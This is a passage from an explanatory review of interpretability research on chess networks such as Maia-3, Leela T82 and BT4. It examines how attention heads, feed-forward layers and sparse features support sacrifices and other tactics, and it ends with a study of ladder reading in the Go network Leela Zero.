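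Neither paper separates sacrifices from other puzzles. Jenner and colleagues split their data only by whether the first two moves land on the same square. They suggest that some heads may specialise in sacrifices, but did not test this. Cruz sorted puzzles by squares and by checkmate, without checking whether the player gave up material.

Pattern 112 is a poor substitute for that check because it includes even trades and misses some sacrifices. For example, a player may leave the queen under attack and move another piece. The opponent then takes the queen on a different square, and if the player mates on a third square, the pattern is 123, not 112.

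The moves in Morphy's queen sacrifice land on b8, b8 and d8, which is pattern 112, and L12H12 matters most in 112 lines that end in mate, as this one does. In the altered version where a bishop blocks the check, the moves land on b8, c8 and d8, which is pattern 123. Removing L12H12 would probably do more damage in the original position than in the altered one even if the head had no special role in sacrifices. A fair comparison would use only 112 positions, separate mates from other lines, and compare first moves that lose material with first moves that begin an even trade.

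## What has been measured for sacrifices

Researchers have tested sacrifices far less directly than forks. The evidence is a demonstration on one position, one row in a table of playing strength, and a larger study of puzzles that Leela solves in a middle layer and then gets wrong.

### One head and Morphy's queen

In one demonstration, removing a single head from Maia-3 23M ended the model's preference for Morphy's queen sacrifice. This is the closest result to the fork experiments. The post does not report which head was removed, how far the move's logit fell or which move replaced it.

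A search for such a head, like the exercise that Litman sets for readers, will usually find something. Suppose that removing any one head changes the network's first choice in 1% of positions, for reasons unrelated to tactics. If the heads act independently, the chance that at least one of the 128 does so in a given position is

$$1 - 0.99^{128} \approx 0.72$$

The assumed 1% is not extreme, since removing a head other than L5H5 from layer 5 of the smaller Maia-3 changed the model's first choice of move in up to 11 of 100 knight forks. Heads that matter little on average can still matter in a particular position. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) reports that in 2019 Michel and colleagues removed each of the 144 heads of the language model BERT and found that most contributed very little. This result is for whole tasks, so it doesn't rule out a large effect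 on a single input.

The demonstration also doesn't show that the sacrifice depends on one head alone, since removing any of several other heads might end the preference too. Morphy's combination works only because the bishop on g5 guards d8, and a network may pass such information along several routes. In Leela BT4, Lin and colleagues studied a queen mate on h7 that relies on a bishop on d3. When they cut the attention links from d3 to h7 in three small units, one each in layers 1, 7 and 8, the probability of the mating move fell only from 28.75% to 23.35%.

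The easiest useful test uses the same position. White's queen can also capture Black's queen on e6 with check, and a pawn then recaptures. Like the sacrifice, this move is a queen check that lets Black take the queen, but it is an even trade. If removing the head lowers both moves' logits equally, the head probably supports queen checks in general.

*Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) makes such a comparison in a transformer that fills in Sudoku grids. On 1,000 boards where two cells each had only one possible digit, the researchers set the output of the neurons associated with one of those cells to its average. The logit of that cell's digit fell by 11.4, while the logit of the other cell's digit rose by 0.66.

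If the head passed this test, the next step would be the four-position comparison described earlier, repeated over many games.

Testing other games is especially important because the Opera Game is famous. Maia-3 learned from games that people played online, and some players may have copied Morphy's moves, so the network could have memorised this combination. A mirror image of the position would help to test this. Black still has the right to castle in Litman's position, so the experimenter would have to remove that right first. Removing it doesn't affect the combination, because Black never gets the chance to castle.

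Litman's work on forks shows how much such controls can change a conclusion. The evidence for L5H5 came from hundreds of positions, yet Litman later wrote that it had given a "spurious picture" of the head, which affected knight moves in general. The evidence for a sacrifice head is much weaker. It shows that in one position, and probably at one rating, Maia-3 ranks the sacrifice first only with some contribution from this head.

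### Higher ratings and the depth of a sacrifice

Litman's study of skill levels includes 350 puzzles that Lichess labels as sacrifices. It measures how the depth of the computation changes when Maia-3 23M imitates stronger players.

Depth again means the move's causal centre of mass across the heads. The ratings rose in steps of 100 for forks of king and queen, and in larger steps for the puzzles.

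Litman shuffled the ratings within each position 1,000 times to test whether the shift in forks was due to chance. The real shift was larger than chance would explain for all four forking pieces (p < 0.001). For knight forks, most of the shift (0.50 of 0.88 layers) occurred between ratings of 700 and 1100, at the lower end of the scale.

In the fork positions, the network's best move other than the solution also comes to depend on deeper heads, even though its probability falls from about 14% to between 6% and 9%. Growing confidence in a move therefore doesn't fully explain the shift. The table gives the excess, which is the solution's shift minus the other move's (0.850 − 0.337 layers for knight forks).

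| Type of position | Excess shift in layers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Knight fork of king and queen | 0.513 | 0.480 to 0.546 |
| Smothered mate | 0.300 | 0.258 to 0.344 |
| Discovered attack (moving one piece opens a line for another) | 0.279 | 0.220 to 0.344 |
| Fork of any kind | 0.202 | 0.156 to 0.249 |
| Mate in one | 0.154 | 0.112 to 0.196 |
| Mate in two | 0.098 | 0.053 to 0.143 |
| Mate in three | 0.115 | 0.062 to 0.164 |
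| Long solution without mate | 0.097 | 0.044 to 0.145 |
| Pin | 0.084 | 0.039 to 0.131 |
| Sacrifice | 0.012 | −0.037 to 0.063 |

Neither a temporary loss of material nor the number of moves to look ahead produced a distinctive shift, although Litman had thought either might. Mates in one, two and three have similar values, and sacrifice is the only one of the 13 puzzle labels whose interval includes zero.

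The result is informative because the interval makes an average excess of more than about 0.06 layers unlikely. But it doesn't show that sacrifices differ from every other tactic. The difference from pins is 0.072 layers, which is only about two standard errors, and with 13 labels to compare, one or two differences of that size could easily arise by chance.

An excess near zero means that the first move of a sacrifice shifts about as much as the best other move on the same board. It doesn't show whether a few heads or many compute the sacrifice. Suppose one head in layer 3 computes a sacrifice at a low rating, and three heads in layers 2, 3 and 4 contribute equally to it at a high rating. The centre of mass stays at layer 3 while the effective number of heads rises from 1 to 3. The excess would also be zero if a dedicated sacrifice head contributed the same amount at every rating and the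 best other move didn't shift.

The same sweeps could show whether the computation is spread out, because they measure the effect of each of the 128 heads in every puzzle. Litman could use these measurements to calculate how much of the total effect comes from the top head in each sacrifice, and to check whether the same head ranks first in many of them.

The value may be low because the Lichess label covers many kinds of sacrifice. For that to be the reason, some kinds would have to shift no more than the best other move, since the average of only positive shifts would still be positive. This is plausible because Litman's results suggest that the shift depends heavily on which piece moves. The best-known smothered mate begins with a queen sacrifice next to the enemy king, so some puzzles with the sacrifice label may belong to a group with one of the largest shifts. Other kinds of queen or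 rook sacrifice may cancel them out. Sorting the 350 puzzles by the piece that moves first would be a simple way to check.

The choice of positions could matter too. The main fork result used only puzzles whose solution was the network's first choice at every rating, but Litman doesn't mention applying this requirement to the sacrifice puzzles. Maia-3 imitates human players, who often miss sacrifices, so Litman may have measured the logits of some moves that the network would not play. The sweep also leaves out the feed-forward layers, which in Leela have an important effect on whether the network plays a sacrifice.

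### Sacrifices that Leela finds and then drops

The forgotten puzzles that Sandmann and colleagues found in Leela T82 include many sacrifices. In one, the solution is for White to capture on c8 with the queen, giving check, then give up the queen and mate on the back rank. Leela instead gives a higher probability to capturing on a7 with the queen, which loses. The table shows the probability of each move when the logit lens is applied after different layers.

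| Read after layer | Queen takes on c8 (wins) | Queen takes on a7 (loses) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.1% | 58.4% |
| 5 | 72.8% | 3.5% |
| 8 | 30.3% | 6.8% |
| 12 | 61.5% | 12.4% |
| 13 | 54.1% | 23.1% |
| 14 (final output) | 28.7% | 63.7% |

Leela's estimate of who will win usually favors the correct move over the one Leela chooses, but only when it evaluates the positions after those moves. Before the queen move, Leela gives White a 12.3% chance of winning. The estimate is 100% after the capture on c8 and 0.3% after the capture on a7. Sandmann and colleagues made the same comparison for all 8,648 forgotten puzzles in their main set, and in 97.0% of them Leela rates the position after the correct move above the position after its own choice.

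The correct move is usually a check or a capture, while Leela's final choice is a quiet move in 68.3% of cases. Sacrifices make up 57% of forgotten puzzles and 26% of solved ones. This difference doesn't show that sacrifices are especially likely to be lost on the way to the output. If they are as common among puzzles that no layer solves, they may be harder for Leela in general.

A middle layer could also rank the right move first by luck, because early layers favour captures and checks of all kinds, and a sacrifice is often both. In the example, the winning capture already has 35.1% after layer 0, when the network has done very little calculation. The later fall might then mean only that Leela has started accounting for the loss of the queen.

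Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier look-ahead experiments on forgotten puzzles. Patching the square of the third move usually had a large effect, as it did in solved puzzles. Probes identified that move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. Cutting the attention weight in L12H12 that links the third move's square to the first's lowered the log-odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. In 61.6%, it had a larger effect than cutting the head's other 4,095 weights together.

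The most informative test covers 2,068 puzzles in which patching indicated look-ahead and the correct move still ranked first after layer 13. Cutting one weight in L12H12 knocked the move out of first place in 29.9% of them, while cutting the other 4,095 weights did so in 9.8%. Also cutting the corresponding weight in L13H3 raised the 29.9% to 44.4%, whereas cutting the strongest other weight in each of the two heads displaced the move in only 7.5% of the puzzles. L13H3 therefore acts partly as a backup for L12H12, which an experiment that removes one component at a time would miss.

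This is probably the best evidence so far that finding a sacrifice can depend on a few connections, because 87.3% of the full set of forgotten puzzles involve a sacrifice. But the correct move was often only narrowly ahead, with a median probability of 39%, so a modest disturbance could change the network's choice. There is also no separate result for forgotten puzzles without a sacrifice, so the two weights may be just as important for other combinations.

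In the remaining 55.6% of puzzles, the correct move remained the top choice. The information may have reached the first move's square by other routes, or the middle layers may have computed the move in a simpler way. Sandmann and colleagues therefore treat their percentages as lower bounds on how often look-ahead is necessary.

### The last feed-forward layer

The researchers read the policy between the last attention stage and the last feed-forward layer to find where Leela loses the solutions. Leela still solved 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles at that point, so in those puzzles the last feed-forward layer alone changes a correct move into a wrong one.

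The last attention stage seems to help. In the main set, the correct move is ranked first after layer 13 in 43.7% of forgotten puzzles, so this share rises during the last attention stage and then falls to zero in the feed-forward layer. It reaches zero partly because a puzzle counts as forgotten only if the final output is wrong.

The last feed-forward layer does more than reject sacrifices. Among the puzzles that the complete network solves, the correct move ranks first after layer 13 in only 76.7%, and the last layer corrects the rest. In the tournament between versions of Leela whose moves were read from different layers, the complete network's rating was about 600 points higher than that of the version without the last layer. Removing the whole layer would recover some sacrifices but make Leela play much worse overall.

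Only attention moves information between squares, so the feed-forward layer can't assess danger across the board by itself. The override becomes visible in the last feed-forward layer, but earlier components probably help produce it.

### Steering against safe play

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that Leela drops sacrifices because it has learned a general preference for safe moves. To measure this preference they used Stockfish 8, a 2016 chess engine whose programmers wrote separate formulas for such things as king safety and threats. If *c* is one of these scores, *s* the current position and *s_m* the position after move *m*, then the preference of a policy π is the change in the score that its moves produce on average:

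$$\Delta c = \sum_m \pi(m)\,[c(s_m) - c(s)]$$

These averages, calculated for every layer, show that the style of play changes through the network. Early and middle layers favour moves that create threats and expose the enemy king. Later layers give more weight to the safety of the player's own king and to reducing the opponent's threats.

The researchers then tried to reverse the change. Using 10,000 positions from games between engines, they calculated which small change in the residual stream would most increase the final policy's preference for a given score. Averaging over positions and squares gave a single direction *v* of 768 numbers. They added it to the residual stream *h* of every square after a chosen layer:

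$$h' = h + \alpha\,\bar{n}\,v$$

Here *v* has length 1, *n̄* is the average length of the activations at that layer, and α sets the strength and sign of the push. The best result came from pushing against the preference for reducing the opponent's threats, after layer 13, with α = −0.5. This push is large, at half the length of a typical activation.

This setting raised the share of solved puzzles in a general set of 10,000 from 88.6% to 92.5%. Leela solved 519 puzzles that it had missed before and missed 129 that it had solved before. To check that they hadn't just fitted the strength to these puzzles, the researchers also chose it on random halves of the set and tested it on the other halves, with almost the same result. They then applied the setting to 8,595 forgotten puzzles not used to choose it, and Leela solved 71.7% of them.

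With the push, Leela solved 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles in the general set and 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved. These percentages imply that nearly half of the 519 gains came from the second group. So the push changes how the network plays, in a way that suits puzzles, as well as uncovering solutions that Leela had already put first.

The result is harder to interpret because puzzle solutions tend to be aggressive. In 98.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the solution begins with a capture, a check or a sacrifice, so a push toward such moves would recover many puzzles even if it had nothing to do with safety. Sandmann and colleagues checked how well each Stockfish score separates these types of move from others. Scores that separate them better also tend to work better for steering, with a rank correlation of 0.45 for the recovery of forgotten puzzles. But three of the four safety-related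 scores work clearly better than this relation predicts. The fourth, the safety of the player's own king, works only slightly better than predicted.

This is a more demanding comparison than random directions, which also did much worse. The result supports the idea that a preference for safety contributes to the override, though it can't fully separate that preference from a preference against forcing moves.

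The layer where a push works best isn't necessarily the layer where the override happens. A push after layer 2, toward exposing the enemy king, reached 92.1%, almost as high as the push after layer 13, but it made Leela fail 186 puzzles that it had solved before. In the forgotten puzzles that this early push recovered, the correct move's probability hardly changed in the middle layers, and about three quarters of the gain in log-odds appeared in the final layer, so the push worked mainly by weakening something near the output.

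### Whether training asked for the safe move

Leela learns from search, so Sandmann and colleagues tested whether its last layer had learned from the search to avoid these sacrifices. They ran the original training search on every forgotten puzzle. On average, 93.1% of the search's visits went to the correct move, which was the most visited move in 99.4% of the puzzles. If these positions had occurred in training, Leela would have learned to play the solution.

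In 77.5% of forgotten puzzles, but only 7.3% of solved ones, the policy read after layer 13 is closer to the search result than the final policy is, by the measure used in training. The researchers conclude that the last layer applies a preference that is sensible in ordinary positions even in rare positions where it is wrong.

Search also compensates for most of the damage when Leela plays as a complete engine. It plays the correct first move in 53.7% of forgotten puzzles when limited to searching eight positions, and in 99.1% when limited to 2,048.

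Sandmann and colleagues say they don't know how the network implements the preference for safety. They have not identified the heads that gather information about danger or the parts of the feed-forward layer that act on it. They found forgotten puzzles in several other Leela networks, but ran the causal experiments only on T82.

### Finding a sacrifice and choosing to play it

In Leela, finding a sacrifice and choosing to play it depend at least partly on different components. Connections in attention heads L12H12 and L13H3 help rank the right move first in the middle layers, and the last feed-forward layer often determines whether it stays first. Finding the sacrifice could be fairly localised and choosing it distributed, or the reverse.

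If removing a head ends Maia-3's preference for Morphy's queen sacrifice, the head may have supplied part of the combination, or it may have counteracted a bias toward safer moves. Both would have the same effect on the final move, but reading the policy after every layer, with and without the head, would help to tell them apart. If the head supplies part of the combination, the sacrifice's probability should stay low in every layer once the head is removed. If the head counteracts the bias, the probability should rise as usual and then fall in the later layers.

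## Splitting heads and layers into smaller features

Leela T82's last feed-forward layer turns many correct sacrifices into wrong moves, but it also corrects many other moves. To find out what rejects the sacrifices, a researcher has to study parts smaller than the layer. Similarly, the attention head L5H5 in Maia-3 5M raises the scores of knight forks and lowers those of pointless knight moves, and removing the whole head can't show whether it does one job or several.

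### Why a head may be the wrong component to count

A network can represent more features than it has dimensions, which researchers call superposition. Leela BT4's residual stream has 1,024 numbers for each square, so at most 1,024 directions can be exactly perpendicular to one another, but far more can be nearly perpendicular. Two random directions typically have a cosine of about 1/√1024, or 0.03. If 30 other features are active at the same strength, their random overlaps with a given feature add up to about √30/32, or 17% of its strength. A network can probably tolerate that much interference, as long as only a few features are active at once.

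Heads in language models also combine unrelated roles. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) split the output of GPT-2 Small's attention layers into features in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*. They inspected the ten features most closely tied to each of the 144 heads and estimated that at least 90% of the heads have several unrelated roles.

Several heads can also share one job, the reverse of one head doing several. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, call the combination of these two patterns "attention superposition". They split the attention layers of the language model Pythia-160M into thousands of small units and traced each unit back to the original heads. About half of the units came mainly from one head, a quarter from two, and the rest from three or more. (The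 paper's main text gives a lower figure for units spread over several heads, about 25%.) One unit, which predicts the word "you" when the text repeats an earlier phrase, comes almost equally from two heads.

Ablation experiments can mislead when a head does more than one job. Suppose heads A and B each supply half the support for a sacrifice and half the support for a fork. Removing either head lowers both moves' scores equally, so the two tactics appear to share the same two heads. If the researcher could separate the jobs, they would find a different unit for each tactic.

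### Transcoders and low-rank sparse attention

A transcoder splits up a feed-forward layer. It is a second network that learns to produce the layer's output from its input, using only a few features at a time. If *x* is the input for one square, the transcoder computes

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(W_E x + b_E), \qquad \hat{y} = W_D z + b_D$$

TopK keeps the *K* largest values and sets the rest to zero. Each number left in *z* is the strength of one feature, and the matching column of $W_D$ is the direction that the feature adds to the residual stream. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains that the list of features must be much longer than the input so that different patterns don't have to share a feature. Researchers interpret a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly.

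Low-rank sparse attention, or Lorsa, does the same for an attention layer. He and colleagues replace the original heads with a much larger number of small ones, each of which moves a single number between positions instead of a whole vector. On a chessboard, the strength of one of these units at square *i* is

$$z_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\,(w_V \cdot x_j)$$

where *A* is the unit's attention pattern and $w_V$ is the direction it reads. The unit adds $z_i$ times a fixed direction $w_O$ to square *i*, and again only the strongest units on each square count. Each term of the sum belongs to one source square, so a researcher can see where the information came from.

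The units are less independent than this suggests. In Pythia-160M, each group of 64 units shares the weights that determine where to attend, because accuracy fell when He et al. gave each unit its own smaller set.

Lin and colleagues trained a transcoder and a Lorsa module for each of BT4's 15 layers, and they call the parts of both "features". Each module has 16,384 features, 16 times the width of the residual stream, and 30 of them are active on each square. The modules have 491,520 features in total, compared with BT4's 480 heads. A single position can have up to 57,600 active features, counting a feature once for each square where it is active.

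Three chess players rated how consistently each feature responds to a single pattern, on a scale from 1 to 5. Transcoder features averaged 4.15 and Lorsa features 3.73, compared with 2.05 for the original neurons.

### Building a pathway for a move

To find the features that support a move, Lin and colleagues change them one at a time. They add a multiple of the feature's contribution to the residual stream:

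$$h' = h + \alpha\, a\, w$$

Here *a* is the feature's strength, *w* is its direction and *α* sets the size of the change. Setting *α* = −1 removes the feature's contribution. The researchers record how much the probability of the move changes, and in their case study they keep the 200 most influential features. They then remove each of these features again and measure how the later ones respond. If a later feature's strength changes by more than 10%, they link it to the removed feature. They call the resulting network of features and links a reasoning pathway.

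As in a sweep of heads, a feature with a backup may not make the list.

### A queen mate on h7

The main case study is the position from the previous section in which White's queen can take a pawn on h7 with immediate checkmate. The black king can't take the queen because White's bishop on d3 guards h7, and Black's rook on f7 is blocked by the black knight on g7. But BT4 gives the mate only 28.8%, less than the 35.8% it gives a pawn capture on g7. This is unusual for BT4, which solves 99.6% of mate-in-one puzzles.

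Three Lorsa features, in layers 1, 7 and 8, carry information about the bishop from d3 to h7. They add similar directions to the residual stream, with pairwise cosines of 0.82, 0.84 and 0.97, compared with an average of 0.17 for random pairs. Cutting their attention from d3 to h7 lowered the probability of the mate only to 23.35%, but steering them with *α* = −2, twice the strength of removal, lowered it to 0.7%.

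Lin and colleagues interpret this as cross-layer superposition, in which several layers supply the same fact, so losing any one of them matters little. The cut lowers the move's log-odds by 0.28, and the steering lowers them by 4.05, about fourteen times as much. If doubling the strength of the change had just doubled the effect, the move's probability would have fallen only to about 19%. The two interventions aren't quite comparable, because the cut affects only what comes from d3, while the steering reverses each feature's whole contribution.

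Redundancy could explain the collapse. Suppose the three features together add an amount *S* along their shared direction and other parts of the network add *R*. Removing the three features leaves *R*, and steering with *α* = −2 leaves *R* − *S*. If *R* is about as large as *S*, removal leaves enough to support the mate, but steering brings the total close to zero, roughly as if no bishop guarded h7.

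But if *R* is small, steering leaves about −*S*, which may never occur in a real position, so the collapse could be an artefact of the intervention. Lin and colleagues found that the effect of a single feature usually grows in proportion to *α* between −2 and 2, which suggests that a push of this size doesn't normally break the network. However, they pushed features one at a time, not three with nearly the same direction.

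The 0.7% figure therefore can't establish how redundant the bishop information is. A researcher could measure how much of the shared direction remains on h7 after the steering, and compare that with the amount in positions where no bishop guards the square. They could also steer equally hard along another direction that has a meaning in chess, as in the study of pins.

An experiment with the black rook is easier to interpret. A Lorsa feature in the first layer marks squares that an enemy rook covers along its rank. In this position it is active on g7 but not on h7. When Lin and colleagues copied its value from g7 to h7, as if the rook defended the pawn, the probability of the mate fell to 9.32%. A feature associated with the knight blocking the rook's protection also became inactive, and one that marks a mating square for the queen lost 31.5% of its strength. This intervention is less extreme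 than steering with *α* = −2, because the feature already takes the copied value elsewhere on the board.

Lin and colleagues also investigated why BT4 underrates the mate. When they remove White's g2 pawn from the board, the probability BT4 gives the mate rises to 91.7%. Removing the feature that marks this pawn has almost the same effect (90.6%). They suggest that the pawn, which protects White's queen on h3, makes BT4 give too much weight to defence.

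The follow-up experiments support this explanation only weakly. Steering a feature for queen exchanges, which the pawn's removal had weakened, raised the probability of the mate by only 3.62 points, out of a total rise of about 62. The pawn feature is also unlikely to be part of a tactic. It marks White's pawns with 100% accuracy, so many other moves probably depend on it.

### Two sacrifices

One additional case is a knight sacrifice on g6 followed by a rook mate on h4, the same squares as in Jenner and colleagues' example. The pathway for the knight move includes a group of features for a rook attack from h4. A Lorsa feature in the last layer carries this information to g6, much as head L12H12 does in T82.

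The pathway also includes features for the black pawn's defence of g6, so the fact that a pawn can take the knight seems to influence BT4's move. Jenner and colleagues found no comparable effect of the opponent's reply in T82, which left open whether that network treats the knight move as a sacrifice or as a safe check. The comparison is between two networks on one position, so it can't settle the question for T82.

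The transfer from a later square to an earlier one also occurs outside sacrifices. In a third case, BT4 moves a knight so that it can defend h7 against a mating threat. Another Lorsa feature in the last layer carries information from h7 to the square where the knight lands.

The second sacrifice is a knight move to e5 in a complicated middlegame. It is the only move that keeps White's advantage, and Lin and colleagues think that even a player rated above 2100 might miss it. BT4 gives it 42.7%. According to their reading of the pathway, the move has several points in its favour:

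- it helps to open the d-file for White's rook;
- it prepares a queen check on f7, with threats of mate;
- it supports the development of White's bishop to g2;
- it takes the knight out of the line of Black's bishop on b7.

The pathway also includes a likely reply by Black's queen, but nothing that explicitly represents how White's knights work together.

The sacrifice on e5 is closer to what Spielmann called a real sacrifice, since the gain is not an immediate mate. One line of calculation can explain the sacrifice on g6, while explaining the one on e5 takes many separate considerations. These explanations are weak evidence of how concentrated the network's computation is. One feature might account for most of the support for the move on e5, and the calculation of the rook mate might be spread across dozens. Measuring each feature's influence in the two pathways would give an effective number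 of features for each sacrifice, although redundancy would distort it as it does for heads.

### Different moves and different tactics

Lin and colleagues also compared the pathways of BT4's two most probable moves in many positions. They took the 100 most influential features for each move and divided the number of features in both lists by the number in either. The last column shows the approximate number of shared features, calculated from their averages.

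| Positions | Mean overlap | Shared features out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 7.05% | 13 |
| Confident: top move at least 80 points ahead | 1.63% | 3 |
| Undecided: top move at most 20 points ahead | 8.39% | 15 |
| Both moves start from the same square | 13.7% | 24 |
| Random features | 0.17% | fewer than 1 |

The overlap is small but well above chance. Removing a feature also affects later features in the same pathway much more than those in the other move's pathway, with average effects of 67.1% and 1.8% in confident positions. Lin and colleagues conclude that BT4 evaluates its candidate moves largely in parallel. They connect this with the output stage, which scores each move from its own two squares. By the last layer, nearly all the influence of the selected features is on those squares.

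Part of the separation may come from the measure, because it uses probabilities. If removing a feature lowers the logit of move *n* by $\Delta_n$, the probability of move B falls by approximately

$$p_B\left(\Delta_B - \sum_n p_n\,\Delta_n\right)$$

Suppose a feature raises the logits of only two moves, A and B, which have probabilities of 90% and 5%. It counts as support for B only if it raises B's logit at least 95% as much as A's. With probabilities of 35% and 30%, half as much is enough. If each move's list contains only features that support it, the lists will overlap least when BT4 gives one move most of the probability, even if both moves depend on much the same computation. Ranking the features by their effect on raw logits would avoid this problem.

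Even a correct measure of this kind wouldn't show that different tactics have different pathways. Two knight forks on opposite sides of the board could have little overlap, although both are forks. A sacrifice and a fork in different positions could share most of their features. To test whether tactics are separate, a researcher would need to compare

$$D = \bar{O}_{\text{same tactic}} - \bar{O}_{\text{different tactics}}$$

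where each term is the average overlap between pathways from different positions. A large *D* would be evidence for separate tactical machinery, but only if the two groups had the same mix of moving pieces and destination squares. Otherwise, features for knight moves alone could make forks resemble one another.

### How well the features match the network and their names

The transcoders and Lorsa modules only approximate BT4. In every module, the average size of the error is below 30% of the average size of the output, and the features explain more than 60% of the variance. The Lorsa modules are least accurate in the middle layers. Lin and colleagues add their changes to BT4's own residual stream, so the part of BT4's output that the modules miss stays in place during the experiments, but it can't appear in a pathway. A tactic could depend heavily on that part and still seem to use only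 a few features.

He and colleagues found that two different decomposition methods tend to make errors in the same layers and on the same words, so some of the missing computation may be of a kind that these methods generally can't capture.

A more practical check is to put the substitute in the network and test whether the network still does its task. Zhang (2026) did this in a master's thesis with a transformer that predicts legal moves in a small version of Othello. The transformer's accuracy was 99.62% originally and between 99.3% and 99.6% with the substitutes. The same check on BT4 could use puzzles that require a sacrifice, since failures on rare tactics may not show up in the average error over ordinary positions.

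The names of the features are also approximate. Lin and colleagues wrote a rule for each feature they interpreted and tested it on up to 1,000 activations. Precision is the share of activations that fit the rule, and recall is the share of cases fitting the rule in which the feature is active. For simple features, such as one that marks enemy knights, both are 100%. The tactical features do less well:

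| What the feature marks | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| A square where the player's queen or rook can give mate | 64.5% | 75.2% |
| A mating threat by the enemy queen | 67.0% | 10.0% |
| A check that costs the player a rook or queen | 71.5% | 11.6% |
| A pawn capture that also gives check or attacks the queen | 74.0% | 7.7% |
| A queen check next to the enemy king | 83.5% | 33.1% |
| A possible enemy check along a partly open file | 98.3% | 39.5% |

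Lin and colleagues attribute the low recall mainly to feature splitting, in which a network feature covers only some of the cases described by its rule. For example, one feature might respond only to mating threats on certain squares, while other features respond to mating threats on the remaining squares.

The number of features counted depends on the size of the dictionary. If a larger dictionary splits one feature into ten equally strong ones that are active together, the effective number rises from 1 to 10 without any change in the network. The transcoders in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* have 163,840 features, ten times as many as those for BT4. A claim that a sacrifice depends on a certain number of features is therefore meaningful only for a stated dictionary, and ideally the pattern should also hold for dictionaries of other sizes.

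### Features in the Maia networks

Monroe and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder on the feed-forward stages of layers 3 and 4 in an earlier version of Maia-3. A feature in layer 3 can help reconstruct the output of both layers, so a pattern that the network processes twice can appear as one feature. Ordinary transcoders and Lorsa modules treat each layer separately, which is why the bishop on d3 needed three features in BT4.

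The researchers found features for forks, pins and many smaller patterns. They annotated features in numerical order, which is arbitrary, to avoid choosing only the clearest examples. Six of the 38 published annotations read "not interpretable". Two others each describe two unrelated patterns, such as a rook in the corner or a possible move by a central pawn, so splitting the layer into features did not always separate unrelated patterns.

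Besides the feature for a knight pinned by a bishop, the sample contains one for a knight or bishop pinned to a rook at the edge of the board. Maia-3 may therefore represent pins as several special cases rather than one general pattern. Monroe and colleagues did not test whether these features influence the model's move. The annotations are based on the positions that activate each feature most strongly, and they might not fit weaker activations.

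In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) did test how features influence the moves of an older network, Maia-2. They chose positions in which Maia-2 blunders when it imitates weak players but finds the best move when it imitates strong ones. They then amplified features related to a chess concept relevant to the position, such as a threat to a particular piece. When Maia-2 imitated players rated below 1200, this raised the share of best moves from 14.4% to 42.7%, while amplifying random features raised it only to 16.3%. Random features are a weak comparison, as the study of pins showed, but the gap is large enough that Maia-2 probably uses something close to these concepts when it chooses a move.

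Jiao and colleagues also retrained only the output layer, separately for each concept, which raised the figure to 82.8%. An output layer trained on one concept lost much of this improvement on positions that involved another. So the information that supports good moves seems to take a partly different form for each concept, at least by the time it reaches the output. This doesn't show that different parts of Maia-2 compute the information for different concepts, because all the retrained layers read the same final activations.

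## Ladders in Go and plans in Sokoban

The tactics examined so far all come from chess, and the networks that play them are all transformers. If one attention head stands out in such a network, the reason could be the game or the architecture. Networks that play Go and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, offer a check on both explanations, because the best-studied ones use convolutions instead of attention heads. A convolutional network keeps its activity in channels, each a grid with one number for every point on the board. Each layer recomputes these numbers from nearby ones, so information moves across the board a point or two per layer, whereas an attention head can connect any two squares in one step.

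### Reading a ladder in Go

Go players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and capture a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. In a ladder, the attacker leaves a group with only one such point. The defender plays there, which gives the group two empty points, and the attacker fills one of them. This repeats in a staircase pattern diagonally across the board until the group reaches the edge, where the attacker captures it. But if another of the defender's stones, called a ladder breaker, is in the path, the group escapes when it reaches that stone. The value of the attacker's next move therefore depends on a distant stone, much as Morphy's queen sacrifice depends on the bishop on g5.

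Most human beginners grasp ladders easily, but ladders are hard for Go programs, and many use separate code to solve them. Leela Zero, an open-source copy of DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, has no such code. (It is a different network from the Leela networks that play chess.) Haoxing Du (2023), in *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, studied how Leela Zero judges ladders. The network has 40 layers with 256 channels each.

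Du generated 50 pairs of boards with the same ladder, one with a breaker and one without, and measured the log probability Leela Zero assigned to the move that continues the ladder. The average was −0.925 without a breaker and −3.375 with one, or probabilities of about 40% and 3%. The sample includes only two starting lengths because Leela Zero performed much worse on shorter and longer ladders.

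Du then patched activations from the board with a breaker into the board without one. If ℓ is the log probability of the ladder move, the effect of a patch is

$$\text{effect} = \frac{\ell_{\text{patched}} - \ell_{\text{no breaker}}}{\ell_{\text{breaker}} - \ell_{\text{no breaker}}}$$

At 100%, the patched part alone makes the network respond as if the breaker were there.

When Du patched each channel in turn, 104 of the 256 had an effect below 1%, and the other 152 had at least a slight effect. But the first five layers contain a bottleneck. Patching channel 118 in just those layers had an effect of 79.9%, enough to lower the move's probability from about 40% to about 6%. The next most important channel, 244, had an effect of 15.7%. The patch to channel 118 replaces only 1,805 numbers, one for each of the 361 board points in each of the five layers.

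The computation is much more spread out before and after this bottleneck. Du identified 154 combinations of layer and channel that feed into channel 118, but together they recovered only 31.5% of the total effect, so most of the channel's input remains unexplained. After the bottleneck, many layers each contribute a little to the final score, and some late ones contribute in the opposite direction.

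Du patched in only one direction. The experiment shows that channel 118 can make the network respond to a breaker that isn't on the board, but not whether the network would still respond to a real breaker that the channel failed to register.

### What the channel responds to

Du also moved one of the attacker's stones so that the board no longer contained a ladder. The policy changed completely, but the activity in channel 118 barely changed. The channel therefore seems to respond to a stone in a certain area whether or not a ladder is heading for it, and other parts of the network must detect the ladder. Litman similarly first took L5H5 in Maia-3 for a fork detector and later found that it affects knight moves in general.

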